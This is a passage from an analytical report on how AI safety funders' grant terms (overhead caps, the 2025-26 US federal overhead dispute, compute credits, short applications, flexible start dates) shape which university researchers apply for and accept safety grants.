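| Stanford, research ideas benchmark | $880,000 | $800,000 |

If overhead was 10 per cent of direct costs, the direct costs of all five grants come out in whole dollars, which would happen by chance for only one total in 11, and four come out in round thousands. The universities therefore probably claimed all the overhead they were allowed and covered the rest themselves. If Texas had charged 55 per cent on all of Aaronson's direct costs, the overhead would have been $825,000 instead of $150,000. The real difference is smaller because universities don't charge overhead on tuition.

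Stanford also has one of the world's strongest computer science departments and is close to Open Philanthropy's office in San Francisco, so it would probably have done well under any terms. Harvard's current policy on overhead began in November 2025, too late to have affected these awards.

MIT is a better test because an investigator's department there has to help cover a shortfall. No MIT academic was on the 2015 list, as predicted. But the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, is an MIT professor, and his colleagues may have stayed away or been ineligible because of the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy later gave MIT $3.6 million for research on trends in AI and its effects, so the university's rules don't prevent large grants.

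**Student budgets.** Liang's grant paid for students, and Aaronson's does too. This fits the prediction, but Open Philanthropy also wanted to train younger researchers, as it said when it funded Liang. It would probably have funded students even if universities had not made such budgets easier to approve.

The 2015 grants don't fit well with the prediction that researchers without a professor's resources would be missing. Recipients included doctoral students, and six of the 32 research projects were at non-profits. Two of them were run through Theiss Research, which administers grants for independent scientists. Researchers without a professor's resources did receive less, however. The non-profit projects averaged about $106,000, compared with $157,000 for the university ones. Grant terms may therefore affect how much money people get, and by what route, more than whether they get any.

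The 2015 withdrawals also complicate the idea that the terms favour well-resourced academics, because some of the strongest applicants, at leading institutions, withdrew. They could presumably find money elsewhere, so a long application for a modest sum was a poor use of their time. Harsh terms might exclude both people who can't afford to accept the grant and people who don't need it. A list of the remaining winners would look much the same whichever effect was stronger.

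Very few academics or universities refuse a grant that Coefficient Giving has recommended, so those discouraged by the grant terms must either never apply or drop out before the funder decides.

The funder can also change the terms for someone it wants, as it seems to have done for Liang. He got a planning grant, four years of money and an open agenda, which an unknown assistant professor could not have expected.

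### Other explanations

At least three other explanations fit the same awards:

- Academics may stay away because the subject doesn't interest them or its problems are too vague, as a forum post called *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues, and its author does not think money is the issue.
- Funders may choose people they already know or whose ideas they share, as Amodei's influence in 2015 and Aaronson's connection with Christiano suggest.
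- AI companies pay far more than universities, so many of the researchers best suited to these grants may have left academia before they could apply.

Academics' interest in AI safety is hard to judge from a grant list, because they can describe existing work as safety research. One commenter on the forum post expected that a university with an endowed chair in AI safety would continue its usual research and add safety language to its press releases. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. Aaronson's interest is clearer, since he had spent two years on AI safety before the grant.

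More than one explanation can apply to the same professor. She may become interested through a former student, get to know a funder that way, and then accept the money only because her university allows 10 per cent overhead.

### What would separate the explanations

The awards above don't allow a controlled comparison because they include only the academics who won, not those who lost, withdrew or never applied. Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals from 2015, and funders' grant lists don't include how much spare funding a professor had or how large her group was when she applied.

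Harvard's new policy could help test whether overhead affects applications for AI safety grants, because it makes professors cover part of a shortfall that Stanford would cover itself. If overhead matters, safety applications from Harvard should have fallen relative to those from Stanford. If interest, networks or industry pay matter more, the gap should have stayed about the same. Funders have the data and could publish counts by university without naming applicants. Two universities would produce only small numbers, so it would be better to include others whose rules changed at about the same time.

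AISI could ask applicants to the Alignment Project whether they had also applied to philanthropic funders and, if not, why. If many cited overhead or short grants, that would support the idea that grant terms affect which academics take the money. Networks would be the better explanation if most had never heard of the other funders.

Funders would also need to survey academics who knew about a call for proposals but didn't apply, including those who have since moved to a company. The most useful questions would be about specific events, such as whether the research office refused a budget or a candidate turned down a one-year post. General questions about obstacles are less reliable, because almost any academic will agree that overhead is a nuisance.

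## What funders can change in their terms, and what each change costs

A funder that thinks its terms deter academics can pay more overhead, shorten its application form or let grantees choose when to start. Every change has a drawback, usually less money for research and sometimes more staff time or less control over the work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research is a good case for estimating these trade-offs because the funder announced a total and published its terms.

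### The 2025 call

In Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if enough good applications arrived. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. The call covered 21 research areas, such as experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' aims during training. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and warned applicants that it would set a high bar in three others. It offered money for five purposes:

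- research expenses, such as cloud computing, data from human contractors and access to commercial models through an API (an interface that lets a researcher's programs use the model)
- single projects, including salaries, which would typically last six months to two years
- start-up packages for new professors and for people still applying for academic jobs
- general support for existing research organisations outside universities
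- new organisations or teams outside universities, which would face more checks and a higher bar

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It then asked the stronger candidates for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, those documents and a short video call would probably be enough. It hoped to decide within about two months of the application, or sooner for some requests covering only research expenses. Applications closed on 15 April 2025.

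Open Philanthropy also wanted to learn how much demand there was, so it encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money. A candidate for a faculty job could ask for a start-up package while still considering a job in industry.

In August 2026, the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, was still preparing another technical request for proposals (RFP). MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with the funder's technical safety team, lists writing a section of "a future RFP" among the tasks. Trainees also handle unsolicited proposals, so academics don't have to wait for the RFP to apply.

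Coefficient Giving's other calls in 2026 were on different subjects. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call, worth $10 million to $30 million, on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting closed on 7 February. Eighteen days later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

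For technical research, the nearest equivalent came from Schmidt Sciences. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two tiers, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to $5 million or more, for grants of one to three years, with a deadline of 17 May. Under the earlier hiring assumptions, extending a grant from two years to three increases a new postdoc's research time from 14 months to 26.

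### What overhead takes from $40 million

If a funder fixes its total spending, each extra dollar of overhead is a dollar less for direct costs:

direct costs = total ÷ (1 + overhead rate)

The table applies this to the $40 million, assuming universities receive all of it and charge overhead on every direct cost. The last column uses the earlier figure of $104,000 a year for a postdoc, including benefits.

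| Overhead rate | Direct costs | Overhead | Postdoc-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, Coefficient Giving's limit | $36.4m | $3.6m | 350 |
| 15%, Harvard's minimum for foundations | $34.8m | $5.2m | 334 |
| 42%, the average universities recover from NIH | $28.2m | $11.8m | 271 |
| 68.5%, Harvard's minimum for companies | $23.7m | $16.3m | 228 |

The 42 per cent comes from a study of about 350 institutions. A House committee summarised the study in a report reproduced in APLU's *FY 2026 F&A Language* (2026), a collection of congressional texts on overhead from an association of public universities. The institutions had negotiated rates averaging 58 per cent but recovered an average of only 42 per cent, presumably because of the costs that the rate leaves out. The third row is therefore a fairer picture of "full" overhead than the fourth, although medical research is a rough guide to computer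 science.

Raising the overhead cap from 10 to 15 per cent would cost about $1.6 million of research, or 15 postdoc-years, if all of the $40 million went to universities. On the same assumption, paying full overhead would cost between $8 million and $13 million. The real costs would be lower because some of the money was for non-profits, which the cap does not cover. If universities received half the money, the increase to 15 per cent would cost about $0.8 million.

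The benefit of raising overhead from 10 to 15 per cent depends on the university. At Harvard, a $550,000 grant with 10 per cent overhead leaves $475,000 for students, postdocs and computing after the professor charges $25,000 of her salary to the grant to make up the shortfall. With 15 per cent overhead, there is no shortfall and $478,261 is left. The funder loses only a small share of her time, and a research scientist without a centrally paid salary could also accept the grant. At the University of Washington, which accepts 10 per cent and covers the rest, the same change would reduce the research budget from $500,000 to $478,261, with no noticeable benefit to the professor.

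Stanford and some other universities accept a funder's low limit on overhead because it applies to everyone. If the funder pays 15 per cent only where a university insists on it, these universities may stop accepting the low limit. A cheaper change is for the funder to state publicly that it will pay part of a professor's academic-year salary when her university requires it.

### The argument over the cap

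When NIH (2025) announced that it would pay every institution 15 per cent overhead, it argued that universities readily take grants from foundations that pay much less overhead than the US government. It cited the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, which pays 12 per cent, and the Carnegie Corporation and the John Templeton Foundation, which pay 15. It also cited an analysis of 72 universities, of which 67 would accept research grants with no overhead. Of the other five, Harvard required 15 per cent, Caltech required 20, and MIT, Michigan and the University of Alabama at Birmingham refused anything below their federal rate.

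A safety funder can also point out that a negotiated rate averages the costs of the whole university, including laboratories with special ventilation and animal houses. A philosopher or a theorist needs only a desk and a library, so the true extra cost of her project is probably well below 55 per cent of its budget. The extra cost may be much higher for a group that keeps its own servers, which need power, cooling and someone to look after them.

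Universities reply that they have to pay the remaining costs from other income. University of California's *Challenges to Full-Cost Recovery* accepts that a university may reasonably subsidise some kinds of funding but describes the practice as unsustainable in the long term. NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, a briefing for the National Education Association, a teachers' union, says universities may agree to it anyway to support junior academics or prestigious work, or to keep up with rivals that accept the same terms. Some universities are less able to cover the shortfall. South Dakota does not let its universities use state money or tuition fees for unpaid overhead, and small institutions rarely have large endowments. A low cap may therefore unintentionally steer safety money towards rich universities.

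The 67 universities are also weaker evidence than NIH suggested, because a university may be able to absorb a shortfall on a small part of its research but not on most of it. According to the NEA, the University of Massachusetts Amherst expected to lose up to $10 million from NIH's cap. A university with a 55 per cent overhead rate gives up at most $225,000 when it accepts 10 per cent on a $500,000 project, so it would need more than 44 such projects to lose $10 million.

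NIH's figures also mix two measures of overhead. Its average of 27 to 28 per cent is overhead's share of the whole grant, while the rates of over 50 per cent that it says many organisations charge are negotiated rates. UC Davis gives the same 27 to 28 per cent for federal research funding generally, which is 37 to 39 per cent of direct costs. Foundations mostly set their limits as a share of direct costs, so the closest comparison is between their 10 or 15 per cent and a federal average of under 40.

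Foundation and federal overhead rates are not directly comparable, because foundations often accept as direct costs some items that federal rules treat as overhead. UC Davis thinks this can often make up for a low limit on overhead. Suppose a funder pays for $500,000 of research plus $50,000 for a share of a coordinator and an office, then adds 10 per cent for overhead. Of the $605,000 total, $105,000 supports administration and buildings, which is 21 per cent of the research budget and more than twice the published rate.

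On balance, a cap on overhead makes sense for AI safety funders, because most universities accept it and the same money would fund about a quarter less research without one. The argument is weaker for a funder that pays 10 per cent overhead and also refuses to pay for coordinators, rent or professors' time.

#### Changing what the percentage applies to

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that also funds global health work, allowed universities overhead of 10 per cent of all direct costs under its 2023 policy. Since February 2025, its *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2025) has counted only the first $25,000 of each subgrant towards those costs, whereas Coefficient Giving allows no overhead on money that goes to partners.

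On a $500,000 budget with $150,000 for one partner, GiveWell would pay $37,500 of overhead and Coefficient Giving $35,000. If five partners shared the $150,000 equally, GiveWell would pay $47,500 and Coefficient Giving would still pay $35,000. Five agreements are more work than one, so GiveWell's rule follows the university's costs more closely. Adopting this rule would cost Coefficient Giving at most $2,500 per partner.

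### The federal dispute over overhead

NIH published its notice on 7 February 2025. The new rate was to apply three days later to new grants and to further spending on existing ones at universities. NIH expected to save $4 billion. A group of states sued on 10 February, and the court blocked the policy on 5 March, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NIH Indirect Costs*. University and hospital associations brought their own cases. The court made the block permanent in April, and the government appealed.

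The Department of Energy, NSF and the Department of Defense announced their own 15 per cent caps in the same year, and judges stopped all of them. The NSF cap mattered most to computer scientists. According to NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026), the cap was to start on 5 May 2025, and NSF suspended it on 20 June after a court struck it down. But NSF also put a clause in new awards to universities that would apply the 15 per cent rate to the whole award if a later ruling allowed it. A university with a 55 per cent overhead rate and $500,000 of eligible direct costs therefore risked losing $200,000 it had already budgeted for.

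#### The rulings and Congress

On 5 January 2026, the appeals court ruled against NIH on two grounds, according to *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable. The cap broke a condition that Congress had attached to the health department's budget every year since 2018, and it was inconsistent with the department's own grant regulations. Congress first imposed the condition after an earlier Trump administration proposal for the same 15 per cent cap.

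Congress then extended similar protection to other agencies. The 2026 appropriations act required NSF, NASA and the Department of Commerce to keep applying negotiated rates as they had in fiscal year 2024, and barred them from spending money to change the rates. It set much the same requirement for the Department of Energy. Under the defence act, as the Senate drafted it, the Pentagon could change its rates only after working with universities on a replacement that lowered them.

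A House bill would have limited NIH overhead to 30 per cent of the award at universities that pay the federal tax on large endowments. That is about 43 per cent of direct costs, a much higher limit than NIH's cap. Congress kept the negotiated rates instead.

The government did not take the NIH case to the Supreme Court by the 6 April 2026 deadline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *White House won’t appeal NIH indirect cost ruling to Supreme Court*. It also dropped its appeals over the other three caps, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of psychology and brain science societies. FABBS notes that the President's budget request for 2027 still included the 15 per cent cap.

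#### The universities' alternative

A group of national associations representing universities announced on 8 April 2025 that they would design a replacement for the old system, and they released their experts' recommendations in June, according to the timeline kept by COGR, which took part. The resulting Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model would use more detailed budgets and accounts to show what each project costs the institution. Its supporters want Congress to adopt it for all agencies, with a two-year transition.

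Congress has told agencies to consider the model but has not adopted it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget is concerned, among other things, that the model could pay large organisations more and leave the system as complicated as before (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*, American Institute of Physics).

A more detailed system for calculating overhead might help safety funders, whatever its effect on federal spending. If universities could state the overhead costs of a mathematics project, a funder could pay that amount instead of choosing between 10 per cent and a rate that includes the cost of animal facilities.

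#### From the NSF's retreat to December 2026

NSF withdrew its cap effective 1 September 2026 and removed the clause from the affected awards. It now accepts negotiated rates unless a call for proposals sets a limit.

On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a rewrite of federal grant regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposal would not change how overhead rates are negotiated, but it would restrict what grants can pay for. COGR, AAU and APLU's *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026) lists publication charges and conference travel among the costs that would need an agency's approval. Grants could not pay for journal subscriptions at all. Agencies could also end awards when the government's priorities change, and the university could not appeal.

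Both parts matter to AI safety academics. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a small travel budget from a philanthropic funder would become more useful to a professor whose salary and students are paid for by an NSF grant. The power to end awards early would weaken one of the main advantages of government money, which is that a three-year grant normally lasts three years.

OMB received at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical. A temporary funding law signed on 2 September 2026 barred OMB from putting the proposal into effect before 11 December, as Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming* explains. Some agencies went ahead separately. According to Inside Higher Ed, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress in November that NSF and the Education Department had proposed similar rules, and that NASA and three other departments were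 trying to add parts of OMB's proposal to their grant policies.

Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that in early December OMB was preparing for another temporary law that would run to 31 March. An extension would not necessarily keep the block, and the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned that none of the funding bills then under discussion included it. So negotiated rates were safe for the time being, but the rules on what a grant can pay for and how easily the government can end it were not.

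### Whether the dispute made universities stricter

The dispute gave universities a good reason to stop accepting low overhead rates from foundations, because NIH used their acceptance as evidence that they didn't need more. But it also made foundations more important to universities that feared for their federal income. The NEA reports that advisers were telling universities to seek more foundation money and to move eligible overhead into direct budgets.

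Harvard's 15 per cent minimum for overhead is older than the NIH dispute. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* dates the pilot policy from 1 November 2025, nine months after the NIH notice, but NIH had already listed Harvard as requiring 15 per cent. Harvard University (2013) had also told its schools to recover as much overhead from foundations as their own policies or the sponsor's published rate allowed. The pilot may have tightened the procedure for making up a shortfall.

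Brandeis charges overhead on gifts, and if a donor refuses to pay it, the department that benefits must cover the charge. Brandeis University's *Gift Overhead Assessment* also sets an extra 7.9 per cent charge on endowment income for fiscal years 2026 to 2028. The stated purpose, "additional institutional investments", is vague, though the dates would fit a university preparing for tighter budgets.

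The University of Utah, like many American universities, accepts a foundation's published limit if it applies to all similar grants. These cases aren't enough to show a general change. A proper test would compare many universities' policies from before February 2025 with their current ones, which is possible because most universities publish them and web archives keep old copies. For now, the federal dispute gives funders no strong reason to raise their limits.

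### Computing and API credits

A funder can give researchers computing instead of money to buy it. Amazon gives credits for the Alignment Project, and Thinking Machines Lab gives credits for its training service. AI Forge asks applicants to list their computing separately so that it doesn't come out of the project budget.

Credits can save overhead. Suppose a Harvard project needs $300,000 of rented computing and $200,000 for people, and Harvard does not count donated credits as part of the award:

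| | All in cash | Computing as credits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs in cash | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Overhead the funder pays, at 10% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Harvard's minimum, at 15% | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Shortfall for the professor | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost to the funder | $550,000 | $520,000 |

The funder saves $30,000, and the professor needs to find $15,000 less. A company saves more because spare machine time costs it less than what it charges customers, which is probably why AI companies often prefer to give credits instead of cash.

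Credits give researchers less flexibility than cash. They usually work with one supplier and expire, and they can't pay the salary of another engineer if a project needs one. They may also arrive before a group has hired anyone to use them. And they can limit what researchers study. Thinking Machines Lab's credits, for example, are for work on models with openly available weights, so they can't be used to study a closed commercial model.

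Independence is a harder problem, because a group that uses a company's credits to look for dangerous behaviour in that company's models has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it. A philanthropic funder can remove the problem by buying access from several companies and distributing it, though it would need staff to negotiate and manage the accounts. Open Philanthropy took a simpler approach in 2025. It offered cash for API and cloud costs, with faster decisions, and let researchers choose the supplier. Cash is better for most philanthropic funders, because the staff time needed to buy and distribute access would cost more than the overhead saved on a few small awards.

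### Short first applications

Open Philanthropy's 300-word form has more or less become Coefficient Giving's usual practice. For its 2026 biosecurity call, Coefficient Giving asked for no more than 500 words at the first stage.

The Alignment Project had about 800 applicants and invited 101 to write full proposals, which allows a rough estimate of the time a short first stage saves. The estimate assumes that a first form takes three hours to write and 20 minutes to read, and that a full proposal takes 40 hours to write and three hours to read. All four times are guesses.

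| | Everyone writes a full proposal | Short form first |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' time | 32,000 hours | 6,440 hours |
| Funder's reading time | 2,400 hours | 570 hours |

The shorter form saves the applicants about 25,600 hours in total, or nearly 13 years of full-time work, and it saves the funder time too. Shorter forms also attract more applications, which would reduce the funder's saving, but there would have to be several times as many to eliminate it.

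A short first form makes the funder's decision worse, because a programme officer who has only 300 words will rely more on the applicant's name, her university and whether anyone he knows has worked with her. This is bad for newcomers, the people such a call is meant to find. Open Philanthropy helps a little by being willing to consider several expressions of interest from one person. A funder could do more by reading the first forms without names, then looking at the names when it chooses whom to invite.

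A short first stage achieves little if the second is long. The 2015 Future of Life Institute round had two stages, and some of its strongest applicants still dropped out between them. So Open Philanthropy's rule for small grants, which requires a plan, a budget and a video call, is the more important half of its 2025 procedure.

### Start dates and payment in advance

A funder can let a grant start on the day the new postdoc starts work. In the earlier example, she worked for only six months of a 12-month grant with a fixed start date, and only two of those months were research, at $26,000 per month of research. If the grant starts when she does, the funder spends the full year's salary it had budgeted and gets eight months of research at $13,000 each.

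Letting a grant start only once the professor has found someone to work on it costs the funder very little. The funder holds the money for a few more months and has to keep track of grants that haven't begun. The main risk is that the professor never finds anyone and the money is unavailable for other projects in the meantime. The funder can limit this by withdrawing the offer if the grant hasn't started within, say, nine months. A government department that must spend its budget within a financial year has less freedom to wait, and so does a funder whose project will be out of date by the autumn.

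There is some evidence that flexibility over hiring changes what academics do. After AISI let Alignment Project applicants include recruitment in longer projects, LSE and King's College London advertised posts with start dates as late as September 2026. AISI did not run a version of the programme without the change, and the universities might have found another way to hire. But it is hard to see how they could have filled the same posts in the four to six months AISI first recommended.

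Payment in advance mainly helps small non-profits that can't easily wait for AISI's monthly payments in arrears. The funder's cost is mostly lost interest. On a one-year, £600,000 project, paying the full amount at the start instead of monthly in arrears means paying six and a half months earlier on average, which costs £13,000 at 4 per cent interest. Paying at the start of each quarter would cost only £4,000, and the funder could still stop if the project went wrong. AISI's offer of one advance payment to organisations that need it is sensible, since universities can wait and paying them early would spend public money unnecessarily.

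### Administrators and start-up packages

A grant can also pay for an administrator to handle hiring, purchasing and reports. A half-time administrator costing $50,000 a year would take a fifth of a $250,000-a-year grant, which is far too much, but four such grants in the same department could split the cost at 5 per cent each. If every grant in a $40 million programme did this, the administrators would cost about $1.8 million, slightly more than raising overhead from 10 to 15 per cent. Researchers would have someone to ask for help, whereas extra overhead goes to the university's general budget.

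At Harvard, such a salary can also count towards the shortfall. Elsewhere the research office may object because, according to UC Davis, federal rules require universities to treat overhead consistently across all their projects. Auditors could raise problems if a university charges an administrator's salary as a direct cost on one grant and as overhead on another. The funder would have to say in its published policy that it pays for project administrators, and the job description would have to cover only work for the funded projects.

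Coefficient Giving has supported another version of this idea by paying an intermediary, BERI, to help university groups. The survey of BERI's users is the best direct evidence that administrative help speeds up research, though respondents were receiving the service for free. An administrator inside the department might work better because she can use the university's systems, or worse because she also has to follow its rules.

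Start-up packages help new professors, who have no students, no spare money and no group to put on a short grant. A package of $400,000 could pay one doctoral student at $70,000 a year for five years and leave $13,600 for travel and computing after 10 per cent overhead. The funder gives up the chance to judge the professor on a small project first, and it commits the money for longer than AI researchers can plan. Some candidates will also turn the offer down for a job in industry. But unlike any later grant, a package that arrives before a professor accepts a post could influence which university she chooses and what her first students work on.

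### How a funder could test its terms

Funders could test some of these changes at almost no cost. After choosing its winners, a funder could offer a random half of them a start date tied to their first hire, then compare how many months of research each group completes. It could test advance payment for small organisations the same way. Neither experiment affects who wins, so applicants have little reason to complain.

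Overhead is harder to test, because the limit has to be the same for every university. The funder could raise the limit for a whole call and see whether applications from Harvard and MIT grew faster than those from universities that cover the shortfall centrally. In a $40 million call, this would cost up to $1.6 million of research. It would be sensible to first survey people who started an expression of interest and never finished it, which would take someone a few days.
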